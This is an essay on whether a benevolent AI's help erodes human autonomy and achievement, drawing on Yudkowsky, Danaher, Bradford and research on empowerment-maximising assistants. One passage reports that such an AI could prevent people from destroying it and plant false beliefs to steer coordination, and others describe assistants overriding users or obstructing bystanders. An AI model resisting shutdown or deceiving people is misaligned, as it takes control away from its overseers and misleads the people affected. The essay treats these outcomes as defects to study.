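# Whether a Benevolent AI's Help Undermines Human Autonomy and Achievement

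## The question and the terms it needs

A benevolent AI is one that aims at people's good and can advance it. Its help could save lives and spare people a great deal of drudgery. It might also leave them with less control over their own lives or fewer achievements of their own. A small literature in philosophy and AI theory covers how that could happen and whether people could accept the help without the loss.

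Suppose a woman has a half-written novel, a feverish child and a job she no longer likes. An AI can finish the novel better than she could, diagnose the child and plan a career that would suit her. It offers to do all three, and she can refuse any of them without the AI treating her worse for it.

The diagnosis is the easiest to accept. The woman wants her child well, and it hardly matters to her who finds the cause. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Free to Optimize* (2009), a blog post on how a very powerful AI should help people. He writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not mind whether he or the AI found the cure. At most, the woman loses a small part of being the one who looks after her child, and that is a poor reason to settle for a worse diagnosis.

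The AI's manuscript gives her what she wanted if she wanted the novel to exist, but not if she wanted to have written it herself, however good the prose is. With the career plan, the AI might start from goals she has already chosen, such as working outdoors and spending evenings at home, and find jobs that meet them, which saves her some research. Or it might tell her what to want. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a plan good enough to follow without question will also settle some of her goals.

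### What the words mean

Help, as Yudkowsky defines it, is one agent steering another's future in roughly the direction the other already steers it. A neighbour who takes the other end of your sofa on the stairs is helping, but he would not be helping if he hauled it to the dump because he thought you would be better off without it, even if he were right. Yudkowsky adds that human helpers leave slack. They cannot foresee or arrange enough to stop a person's own actions from affecting what happens to her, so she always has something left to do, though a much more intelligent helper might leave her very little.

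An offer is help that the person may refuse without penalty from the helper, as when a friend driving to the airport at six has a spare seat. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), treats coercion, by contrast, as a threat to leave someone worse off than some existing baseline. He gives the example of a health app that threatens users with higher insurance premiums unless they follow its advice. The definition of an offer specifies a penalty from the helper because refusing can also hurt the person for other reasons. Suppose every other novelist in the woman's genre accepts the AI's help and publishers come to expect a book a month. Refusing would then put her at a considerable disadvantage, even though the AI has not penalised her.

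Autonomy is governing one's own life by choosing one's ends and acting on them, without being subject to another's will. Someone who leaves a law degree for her own reasons to become a baker exercises autonomy even if the bakery fails. Danaher uses Joseph Raz's 1986 account, which sets three conditions for an autonomous choice: the person must have a rationale for it that she can understand, an adequate range of valuable options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. The career plan could fail any of these. The woman might follow it without knowing why it suits her, see only the one job the AI put in front of her, or choose from a list the AI had arranged to produce the choice it preferred. The plan could also help her meet the conditions. Danaher points out that people often face more options than they can think through, and that an assistant that cuts the list down to what they care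 about may leave them better able to choose.

An achievement is a result that a person deserves credit for because they brought it about competently and with difficulty. A beginner who masters a hard piano piece after a year of practice has achieved something. Danaher gives the contrasting example of a man who tells his partner that he did the vacuuming when his robot did it. At best, the man can take credit for deciding to buy and use the robot. Autonomy and achievement often occur together, and Danaher treats them together, but a person can have one without the other. A woman who understands exactly what she is doing and freely asks an AI to write her last ten chapters has autonomously chosen to give up an achievement. A conscript who swims a river under orders has achieved something that he never chose to attempt.

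Two further terms classify help by what is at stake for the person receiving it. Crucial help gives a person something they need to live or to keep making choices, such as rescue from drowning, or rent for a family about to be evicted. Convenient help saves a person effort, time or discomfort when nothing they need is at risk. For example, Danaher's bank has software that sorts his spending into categories and suggests a budget. He finds this task extremely boring and had failed at it several times, and he now saves more each month.

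Crucial help is easily confused with decisive help. Help is crucial when the stakes are high, and decisive when the person would not have reached the goal without it, however minor the goal. If the child has meningitis and no doctor within reach would have recognised it in time, the AI's diagnosis is both crucial and decisive. If the paediatrician down the road would have spotted it within the hour, the diagnosis is still crucial but not decisive. Help can also be decisive without being crucial, as when a friend supplies the last answer in a crossword that the solver would not otherwise have finished. An app that books a train the user was about to book herself gives help that is neither.

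High stakes are a reason to accept help, whereas decisive help is a reason to wonder whose result it is. Someone who confuses high stakes with decisiveness may overlook that help with a low-stakes task can reduce a person's credit for the result, as the crossword example shows.

The terms "crucial" and "convenient" also don't cover every case. Suppose the woman could never have finished the novel alone. The AI's help is not crucial, because she does not need a finished novel to live or to go on choosing. But it does more than save her time, because without it there would be no book. Much of what people most want to do for themselves is like this. It matters a great deal to them, but they do not strictly need it and may well fail at it. Anyone who wants to protect autonomy and achievement by accepting crucial help and declining convenient help has to decide whether to accept help in these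 cases.

### Where the question comes from

Much of the modern discussion goes back to science fiction. Iain M. Banks began his Culture novels with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 and wrote them until shortly before his death in 2013 (Strange Horizons, 2014). The Culture is a spacefaring civilisation of humans and intelligent machines that has done away with money and want, and superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. In his essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes human labour there as indistinguishable from play or a hobby, and concedes that people hate to feel useless as well as exploited. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks’ Culture Novels* (2017) dates the essay to 1994. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, who now fund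 AI, have all said they like Banks's work.

Yudkowsky's Fun Theory series, posted in December 2008 and January 2009, was in part a reply. It was about what a good future would contain. In his introduction, which PeerInfinity copied to a wiki, he explains that he wrote it because opponents of longer lives and technological progress kept predicting endless boredom, and because critics such as George Orwell had observed that authors seemed unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he criticized the Culture directly, complaining that its Minds do not need the humans, while the humans need to be needed. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, he advises would-be designers of utopias to ask what the inhabitants could do for themselves, with their own brains and bodies or tools they understand how to build.

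Not all of Yudkowsky's readers wanted this. In an exchange posted under *local ordinances of fun* (2012), a reader writing as Alicorn did not mind other people living by their own strength, but objected to anyone enforcing it. She liked using tools for the things she was good at, and did not want to spend fifty years working out how to fire ceramics before she could cook. Her complaint is fair, and it applies to other arguments besides Yudkowsky's. Nearly everything a person does depends on help from somebody, including whoever made the pots, so help cannot be harmful in itself. Anyone who argues against the AI's help has to show how it differs from this ordinary kind.

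Danaher (2018) wrote about assistants such as Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana, which people use to pick a film, plan a trip or file their taxes. He treated their use as a kind of outsourcing whose merits depend on the task. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024), a philosopher best known for his warnings about superintelligence, asked instead what would follow if its development went well. He described a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. The Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow" by comparison, because they still have scarcity and sickness, though governments share things out fairly and everyone gets good medical care. A *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes Bostrom's change of subject as a move from the existential threat of AI to an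 "existentialist" one.

Even the easy case of the sick child would be less easy in Bostrom's world. In a passage that The Independent quotes, he suggests that an AI could one day build a perfect substitute for a parent, and that people who insisted on raising their children themselves might then be harming them slightly. That is much harder to accept than an AI's diagnosis, which is a means to the child's health. Raising a child is also a relationship, and a parent who hands it over loses something that better care for the child can't replace.

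Some of the help discussed in these works already exists. In 2018 Danaher described messaging services that learned a user's style and suggested replies, and apps that sent affectionate messages to a user's partner on a schedule. The woman can now also get chapters and career plans from an AI. But a helper that she can trust completely and that does almost everything better than she does remains hypothetical.

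### Why the AI is assumed to be benevolent

Assuming that the AI means well sets aside most of what people fear about AI. A malicious AI could sabotage the novel, an incompetent one could miss the meningitis, and one with a company behind it might steer the woman towards whatever career pays the company best. Danaher gives some weight to the worry that commercial assistants will serve their makers' interests at the user's expense. These harms are serious, but they come from malice, error or divided loyalty, and a better AI or owner would prevent them. Any harm that remains without them comes from the help itself. More good will would not remove it, and more competence could make it worse, since a more capable helper leaves less for anyone else to do.

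An obvious objection is that an AI that really aimed at the woman's good would know that she cares about running her own life and writing her own book, and would adjust its help so that no problem remained. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He argues that if people can state firmly which kinds of help they do not want, then building an AI that respects the preference is a further task for its designers and no longer a puzzle about values. But until people can say what they stand to lose by accepting help, and when the loss is worth bearing, a benevolent AI will know no better than they do when to hold back.

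Even from such an AI, help might do harm in several ways. The AI might settle the outcome before the woman acts, like the one in Yudkowsky's example that tops up a person's earnings to exactly a million dollars. It might do so much of the difficult work that the result is no longer to her credit. The offer alone might spoil her attempt, because a writer who knows she could ask for a better ending may find her own struggle with it less real, even if she never asks. Help that she can count on might weaken her reasons for trying and, over the years, her skill. She might defer to the AI's judgement so often that she stops deciding anything herself. She might come to depend on a helper that could interfere with her life at will, even if it never does. The AI might also substitute its judgement for hers on matters that are hers to decide, by choosing which help to give her and which to withhold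 for her own good.

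## Help that settles the outcome before the person acts

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky worries that a helper could be strong enough to cut the link between a person's choices and what happens to her. In his example, an AI's goal is for a person to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts from detailed knowledge of her mind and circumstances that she will earn $999,750 on her own. So it gives her $250, and she goes on to earn the $999,750 as she would have anyway.

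You could judge how much of the million dollars is your own doing by the share you earned, which is 99.975 per cent, with the AI supplying the other 0.025 per cent. You could also judge it by what would have happened otherwise. If you had stayed in bed, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the whole $1,000,000. You were going to have a million dollars whatever you did, so your work made no difference to how much you ended up with.

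The second answer is that your work lacks counterfactual dependence. An outcome depends counterfactually on a person's action if the outcome would have been different had she acted differently. For example, whether a lamp is lit normally depends on its switch, but not if an electrician has wired the lamp to stay on.

Yudkowsky then describes another AI, which gives you a flat $1,000,000 on top of the $999,750 you earn, for a total of $1,999,750. Its gift is 4,000 times as large as the first AI's and makes up just over half of what you have, so by share of the total it has done far more for you. But it has interfered less if the measure is how much your total depends on your own work, because every dollar you earned added a dollar to it.

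If X is what you earn and Y is what you end up with, the two policies are:

- Top-up: Y = max(X, 1,000,000)
- Flat gift: Y = X + 1,000,000

| You earn (X) | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Until you reach the million, each dollar you earn reduces the top-up by a dollar and leaves your total unchanged, whereas under the flat gift it always raises your total by a dollar.

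Even a large gift can make your work irrelevant to the outcome. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that gives you the same $1,000,000 because it wants you to have exactly $1,999,750. If you had earned less, it would have given you more, so your work would again have made no difference to the total. Your bank statement would look the same as under the flat gift. To find out whether your choices counted, you therefore need to know what the AI would have done if you had chosen differently.

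A commenter objected that the top-up leaves plenty depending on you, since you can pursue wealth and get a pittance from the AI and a working life, or do nothing and get a fortune and a life of leisure. This is true, and it shows that we have to ask which outcomes depend on you. With the top-up, your choices no longer affect how much money you end up with, but they still determine how you spend your days. That is a small loss for someone who enjoys her work and hardly thinks about the pay. It is a much larger one for someone who took a second job to clear her family's debts and learns that they would have disappeared anyway.

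### What prediction adds

Yudkowsky's AI gives you $250 and leaves before you earn the rest. If you stop working then, $250 is all you will have, so someone who judges by shares can say that the million depends on you. Your total would clearly not depend on your work if the AI instead waited until you had finished earning and then made up any shortfall.

Yudkowsky's answer relies on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor shows you a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take only that box. Some people take both, because the money is already in place and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed one alone. Others, called one-boxers, take only the closed box, because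 people who do so get the million. They reason that if they had been going to take both, the predictor would have left the closed box empty.

Yudkowsky is a one-boxer and applies the same reasoning to the $250. If he had been going to decide against working, the AI would have foreseen it and given him $1,000,000. A two-boxer would hold the gift fixed and conclude that Yudkowsky's work mattered. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, but the argument as a whole doesn't depend on it. An AI that stays and makes up any shortfall afterwards breaks the link between work and outcome on either account, and a benevolent AI that wants you to have a million dollars has little reason to leave before then.

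The detail of the forecast also matters. If the AI could only guess your earnings from your trade and your town, its gift would be the same whether you worked hard or not, and every dollar you earned would add to your total. If it could foresee 80 cents of every dollar you would lose by slacking, it would make up the 80 cents and you would bear the other 20. Your effort would then make a fifth of the difference to your income that it would make without the AI's help.

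A determinist might ask why forecasting matters if physics has already settled what you will do. Yudkowsky replies that you are part of physics, which produces your future partly through your own decisions. A decision is still yours even if someone could predict it. The problem arises when an AI considers the alternatives before you do and chooses the outcome itself.

### Judging a helper by its reasons

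Suppose one AI gives you $250 to bring you up to a million dollars, and another gives everybody $250 on their birthday. Either way, you receive the same money and do the same work. It seems odd to welcome one gift and resent the other when the only difference is the computation behind them. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and admits it is a little scary. A benevolent AI would have to satisfy preferences about its reasoning, its actions and their results. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem also usually defend their choice by saying they only care about what works.

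He answers that people can reasonably care how they reach a result, and that the AI's reasoning affects the result anyway, since an AI without the million in mind would hardly have chosen exactly $250. A commenter gave a better answer, which is that what matters is how the AI would have acted had you worked more or less, not the algorithm it used. The birthday AI would have given you $250 regardless, while the other would have changed its gift to cancel the effect of your working more or less. Two AIs with different software would be equally good or bad helpers if they responded to you in the same way. Another commenter added that the difference in outcomes should be proportional to the difference in what you do.

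People already judge one another like this. A father races his daughter and slows down so that she wins by a step, though she ran as fast as she could. If she later learns that he would have let her win even if she had walked, she will probably think less of the victory, and she doesn't need a theory of how his mind works to do so.

In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether two people could be in the same brain state and yet be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said they could, because by "fun" he meant what is worth having, and he compared loving a real person with loving a puppet you mistake for a person. Anyone who thinks that only experience matters will reject this and see no harm in the top-up as long as you never find out about it. But people who want to affect their lives, and not just feel that they do, have a reason to object even to help they never notice.

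### Floors and targets

Now suppose the AI promises only that you will never have less than $20,000. This policy, Y = max(X, 20,000), has the same form as the top-up. But if you earn $999,750, the AI adds nothing, and your total is what you earned. The amount you earn makes no difference to your total only if it is below $20,000.

The two promises differ in how many of the incomes you might actually earn fall within this range, where earning more doesn't change what you end up with. Suppose a baker will make between $30,000 and $90,000 a year, depending on how she runs her shop. A $20,000 floor never changes her income, but a million-dollar floor gives her the same income however she runs the shop. Whether a floor is low depends on the person's prospects. Someone who can earn at most $15,000 will end up with $20,000 whatever she does, so for her the $20,000 floor works like a target.

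A flat payment of $20,000 to everyone, Y = X + 20,000, would let her keep what she earns on top, but it would cost more because the baker would get it too. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* proposed such an unconditional income. Another wanted safety nets with fixed rules that pay a set amount each week for a set number of weeks, and disliked the idea of an official deciding case by case whether the money would only encourage him to laze around the house.

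Unlike steering a person to a target outcome, insurance can offset bad luck without cancelling the effects of her choices. Suppose a flood wrecks the bakery. Without cover, years of careful management could leave the baker no better off than years of neglect. If an insurer replaces what she lost, what she has afterwards depends more on how she ran the shop. In practice, insurers cannot always tell bad luck from carelessness, so their payments offset some of the effects of both. A well-informed AI could probably separate them better.

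An AI that protects people from ruin is not necessarily running their lives. That protective floor might still lead people to try less, and somebody has to decide how high it should be, which depends on what counts as crucial help.

### Measuring how much actions matter

So far, dependence has been a matter of comparing cases. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a way to put a number on something close to it. Empowerment, as they call it, is the information capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the environment, to what the agent later senses. Imagine an observer who sees only the result and has to work out which action you took. The more the result can tell the observer, the more empowered you are. In symbols, with A for the action and S for the later state:

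E = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about the result before you know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know it. The difference, I(A; S), is the mutual information. The maximum is taken over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions, because empowerment concerns what you could do rather than what you usually do.

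Suppose you can work and earn $999,750 or idle and earn nothing, and the AI gives you money afterwards. Under the top-up, you end with $1,000,000 either way, so H(S) is zero and your empowerment is 0 bits. Under the flat gift, you end with $1,999,750 if you work and $1,000,000 if you idle. If you choose each with probability one half, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S | A) is 0, so your empowerment is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit with no help or with a $20,000 floor.

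The floor makes a difference if you can also take a part-time job that pays $15,000. The three actions then lead to three different totals under the flat gift or without help, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With the floor, the part-time job and idleness both leave you with $20,000, so there are only two possible totals, or 1 bit.

Help can also increase a person's influence over her life, as the flood example shows. If the baker works, there is an even chance that a flood destroys everything she makes, and if she idles, she makes nothing. Her empowerment is only about 0.32 bits, because an observer who sees her with nothing cannot tell whether she worked. If an insurer replaces whatever the flood took, her empowerment rises to 1 bit.

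Empowerment does not measure how much the results differ, so a policy under which working made you only one cent richer would also score 1 bit. The score depends on what you count as the result, and if you include how you spent your time, the top-up scores 1 bit too. The measure also does not settle the argument about Newcomb's problem, because the score depends on when you start the calculation. If you start just after the AI has handed over $250 and left, working leads to $1,000,000 and idling to $250, which is 1 bit. The score is zero only if you start before the forecast and let the gift vary with your decision.

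### Assistants trained to raise it

Empowerment appeals to engineers because an assistant can try to increase it without knowing what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to do this with real users. It gives the example of a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk, which leaves the choice of destination to them.

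The first test used a gridworld, a simulated board on which agents move from square to square. An assistant could move the blocks that surrounded a simulated person. When the blocks trapped the person in the centre, an assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from a list of two possibilities succeeded every time if the true goal was on the list, taking 2.57 steps on average. If the true goal was not on the list, it succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, because it sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps. Aiming at the goal is therefore quicker when a helper knows exactly what the person wants, but maximising empowerment is safer when the helper might be wrong.

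Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot sharing the controls. Du and colleagues could not calculate empowerment fast enough for live play, so they rewarded one copilot for a rough substitute, the variety of places the craft could reach. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with that copilot and 17 per cent with a similar one without that reward. They also felt more in control with the first copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

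When the researchers put too much weight on empowerment, the copilot overrode players who were trying to land and made the craft hover. Hovering left more options open than landing did. A helper that always kept a person's options open could obstruct her as much as one that chose for her, since most of what people want, such as marrying or finishing a book, means giving up alternatives.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used a variant called effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions a person actually takes rather than the best ones she could take. They compared the ideal assistant to a parent who equips a child to make decisions instead of dictating the best outcome. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain level of success on average. The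 proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world and that she could eventually reach any of them. Real people's goals are not spread evenly. Very few people want to be locked in a cupboard, for example, so an assistant that makes this easier to achieve helps almost no one.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Their method uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code is. The assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer is likely to face a choice. In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would rather use this assistant than the same model without the training and with its suggestions capped in length. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person,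 compared with 333 for the other, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. In tests with a simulated programmer, the success rate on hard problems was on average 192 per cent higher than with a conventionally trained assistant.

This is a small study of competitive programming with a small model, and it measured what people liked and kept, not how much they felt in control of the result. Its use of prediction is still interesting, because the assistant forecasts what you will type to tell when to hand back control, whereas Yudkowsky's AI forecasts what you will do so that it can determine the result. The weak point is the assumption that predictable choices are unimportant. A novelist's friends may all know that she will kill off the hero, but she may still want to decide it herself.

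Help that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a bystander into small gridworlds where an assistant was helping a user. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49 to 96 per cent. The worst of these froze the bystander when the bystander moved near the user. Others stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or left the bystander shut in a corner the user never needed.

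None of these assistants aimed to harm the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest an office version, in which a manager's scheduling assistant keeps booking the best meeting rooms until nobody else can plan their own work. When they trained the assistant to raise both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52 per cent of the layouts where there had been harm, with no significant effect in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The effects will not be the same size in a city as on a five-by-five grid, but the conflict between user and bystander will probably remain. An AI that helps everyone has to decide how much of one person's influence to trade for another's, and the empowerment measure does not settle that choice.

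Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the original measure of empowerment does not adequately reflect whether people can get what they want. Suppose you can pick one of two lottery tickets, each with an even chance of two prizes, and all four prizes are different. An observer who sees your prize can tell which ticket you took, so your empowerment is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if you could choose directly between two prizes, but with the tickets you cannot be sure of getting any particular prize.

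Their alternative starts from C, the chance that a person would attain each goal she might have, discounted for delay. Her power is log₂ ΣCᶻ, where z is greater than 1 (they favour 2). With z at 2 and no discount, two certain prizes give 1 bit and the pair of lottery tickets gives 0. The formula also allows for human error. An AI that followed it would therefore stop adding options once having more led people to choose badly, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. It would also combine different people's power in a way that gives most weight to those with the least, which is one answer to the bystander problem.

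Heitzig and Potham prove results about simplified situations and have not yet tested the formula on people. They also list some unwelcome consequences. The AI would usually let people pause it but would often prevent them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. It might also give people false beliefs about one another where true ones would lead them to coordinate badly. An AI that did this would be steering people again, even if their score went up.

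### Stable rules in place of intervention

Yudkowsky's own solution came from the law. He had always thought that courts follow precedent out of respect for the past, which seemed foolish to him because later judges ought to know more. He then learned that the usual justification is predictability, which lets people sign contracts and make plans knowing how a court will treat them. On this view, a judge's job is to provide a setting in which people can improve their own lives, rather than to make each case turn out as well as possible.

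He proposes that a powerful AI might help in the same way, by giving people a world with better rules, stable and intelligible enough for them to use, and otherwise leaving them alone. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes accordingly, whereas they pray to gods because they hope a god will make an exception for them. One commenter listed accidental death, illness and asteroids among the things the new rules might cover.

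Work on empowerment gives this some support. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found, in simulations with several agents, that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another whose behaviour it can't predict accurately. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple case with a perfectly rational person, an AI that wants to increase her power does at least as well, and usually better, by committing in advance to a fixed way of responding to her. She can then plan around it. An AI that judged each case afresh might make better decisions but leave her unable to predict the results of her own.

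Besides being stable, the rules have to let results vary with what people do. The top-up follows a stable and intelligible rule, "Everyone who earns less than a million dollars will be brought up to a million," but everyone below that line ends up with the same amount. Even if results did vary, an AI that could foresee in detail how each person would fare under every possible set of rules could choose the set that gave a particular person a particular life. Having to apply the same rules to everyone would limit how precisely it could do this, but would not rule it out. A commenter raised a similar concern when he asked for fundamental choices and not just choices within a scheme the AI had devised.

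Another commenter doubted that people could use the rules at all. A rule like "nobody dies by accident" is more complicated than gravity, because something has to decide what counts as an accident, how much risk a climber may take and when to step in. Running such rules might require an intelligence, and people would then live under an alien mind they could not understand. The commenter thought it might then be better for the AI to seem like a person, since people are good at predicting other people.

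Yudkowsky replied that rules can be complicated and still be easy to predict. A judge's reasoning is far more complex than the equations of electromagnetism, but people find the judge easier to anticipate because they can reason in much the same way. He argued that the process that produces the rules can be beyond human understanding as long as people can understand the rules themselves, and that an AI that understood people could require the rules to be intelligible to them.

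He conceded that modern law fails this test, since nobody can know all of it, and suggested that a person should be able to read all of it in a month. Other commenters doubted that this was possible. When one of them sketched a tax code about a page long, another pointed out that a single popular American tax credit takes up several pages. A short rule leaves hard cases open, and somebody then has to settle them with the case-by-case judgement that the rules were meant to replace.

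An AI could ease this problem by telling people in advance how a rule would apply to them, as a good lawyer does. The climber could ask whether it would catch her on a particular route and get a reliable answer before she set out. She could then plan, but she would be asking the AI what her own actions would lead to, and would understand the rules only as far as it explained them.

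## What help takes away from an achievement

An outcome can depend entirely on a person's choices without being much to her credit. If the novelist asks the AI for an ending, she gets one, and if she doesn't ask, her book stays unfinished. Whether you reach the tenth floor in a lift also depends on you pressing the button, but pressing it earns you little admiration. To see what the novelist loses when the AI writes her ending, we need to know what she would have had by writing it herself.

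### Difficulty and competence

In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a blog post about her book *Achievement*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that difficulty and competence turn a process with a product into an achievement. The product can be a thing, such as a novel, or a state of affairs, such as standing on a summit, and it need not be valuable. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay's first ascent of Everest was a great achievement, even though being on top of a mountain is of little use to anyone.

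Difficulty depends on the person. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for Bradford, but it is for Jim, who has one arm. Difficulty also depends on the method. A helicopter makes the trip to the top of Everest easy for a passenger, who has therefore not achieved what a climber has. Flying the helicopter there is extremely hard, and Bradford's later essay *Failure* adds that it would certainly be an achievement, because the conditions are so dangerous that it had been done only once when she wrote.

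The competence condition rules out flukes. In one of Bradford's examples, Charlie, who has never played golf, swings wildly while facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. But Bradford doesn't require a method that would usually succeed. The developers of penicillin had a good deal of luck, and the winner of a close race might easily have lost, but they understood what they were doing well enough to deserve credit for the result.

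Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty can be valuable even though people go to great lengths to avoid it. Perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle, holds that exercising characteristically human capacities is good for us. Reason is the usual example of such a capacity, and Bradford adds the will, which includes the ability to exert effort. Doing something difficult exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. She argues that using both in a single process gives achievements much of their value.

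This seems to imply that we should all wash our clothes by hand. Bradford answers that most of us have better things to do, some of them harder. She also points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could buy better, and that what people do in their free time is good evidence of what they value for its own sake. Her account therefore gives a benevolent AI a reason to leave some difficult things to people even if it could do them better. It doesn't give the AI a reason to keep life hard in general, because people who spend all day on chores have no time for more worthwhile challenges, such as writing a novel.

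### Four variables and three ways of working with machines

Danaher and another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, built on Bradford's account in 2021 to work out what automation does to achievement in paid work. They assess an achievement by four variables, which Lucas Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, also uses in his reply to them:

- The value of the output. Other things being equal, a cure for a disease is a greater achievement than a win at Go, though the win counts too.
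- The person's causal contribution. She must play a significant part in producing the result, and it must not be mostly luck. A lottery winner would not be rich if he hadn't bought the ticket, but he hasn't achieved his wealth.
- The cost of her commitment, including effort, time, attention and stress. A professional runner may suffer less during a marathon than a beginner but has given up years to training. The cost can't be arbitrary, so you don't earn extra credit by running in lead boots.
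- Voluntariness. The conscript who swims a river under orders has achieved something, though perhaps less than a volunteer would.

Danaher and Nyholm offer no formula for combining the factors on their list, only an overall judgement. Unlike Bradford, they count the value of the output, and they consider cost, which is a broader notion than difficulty. They suggest that an opera Mozart wrote with less effort than a lesser composer would have needed may be no less of an achievement. Scripter cites the philosopher Sukaina Hirji for the related point that achievements can draw on capacities such as creativity as well as the capacity for hard work. If she is right, an AI that does the creative part of a job and leaves the toil to a person takes away a larger share of the achievement than of the hours.

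Some machines replace workers altogether, while others leave people with jobs alongside them. Danaher and Nyholm describe three arrangements of the second kind. In a car factory, people might direct the machines by designing a car that robots build, maintain them by repairing robots that break down, or follow their instructions by assembling a car that an algorithm has designed.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that all three arrangements can reduce a worker's achievements. Mechanics who repair the robots keep the factory running but make no cars. Danaher and Nyholm compare them to a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary for the concert but less valuable than the performance. People who follow an algorithm's plan have little room for creativity. Workers tend to put in less effort in every case, because saving effort is usually why a company buys the machine. As the machine does more,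 they also cause less of the result. How voluntary the work is changes least, since most people already work because they need the money. These changes can leave an achievement gap, in which something good happens but no human can claim enough credit for it.

The argument is weakest for people who direct machines. An engineer who designs a car and never touches a spanner seems to have lost very little. Danaher and Nyholm reply that only a lucky few get such jobs, and that machine learning weakens even their claim to achievement. AlphaGo's programmers did not work out the moves that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and some of those moves surprised them. Still, while they may have no claim to the moves, they have a strong claim to the program, because building one that could find such moves was extremely difficult and nobody had done it before.

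Danaher and Nyholm list four possible responses. Employers could make up for lost achievement with other things that give work meaning, such as good company, new skills and more freedom over how to do the job. They could keep a human touch in the product, for example by having machines make tables and workers carve a design into each one. Workers could take more pride in what the whole team produces. Or people could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family life.

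Danaher and Nyholm admit that the first and third responses may sound hollow to someone whose remaining task is to staple documents together. The carved table is more promising, but it relies on customers preferring human work to a machine's. The last response would suit many people with tedious jobs. But a benevolent AI that does almost everything better than people would also be available at home, so that response would not put achievement out of the AI's reach.

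### Five grades of help with a proof

If you cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, you can't cover the remaining 62 squares exactly with 31 dominoes, each lying on two adjacent squares. The proof is short but hard to find if you have never seen it.

Every domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each colour. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, which the dominoes cannot cover.

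Suppose a retired postman has spent three weeks trying to prove this. He then asks an AI for one of five kinds of help. The AI might (a) point him to a textbook on methods of proof that doesn't mention chessboards; (b) check a proof he has written and tell him if a line doesn't follow; (c) give him a hint, such as "Look for something that is true of every domino, wherever you put it"; (d) tell him the key step, that each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour; or (e) write out the whole proof.

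| The AI's help | Value of the output | His causal contribution | Cost to him | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Points to a textbook | A proof | Finds and writes the proof | Three weeks, then more study | Yes |
| (b) Checks the proof | A proof he can be surer of | Finds the proof and repairs any mistakes | Three weeks, then any repairs | Yes |
| (c) Gives a hint | A proof | Finds the key step after a nudge | Three weeks, then more thought | Yes |
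| (d) Supplies the key step | A proof | Counts the squares | Three weeks and a minute | Yes |
| (e) Writes the proof | A proof | Asks for it and reads it | Three weeks | Yes |

His credit falls a little at (c) and very sharply at (d) because his causal contribution shrinks. At (c) he still has to see that colour is the thing to look at, while at (d) he only has to subtract two from 32. The output is much the same throughout, he chose to ask each time, and his effort barely changes because he has already put in his three weeks. If he had asked on the first morning, his effort would also have been low at (d), and he would have even less to be proud of.

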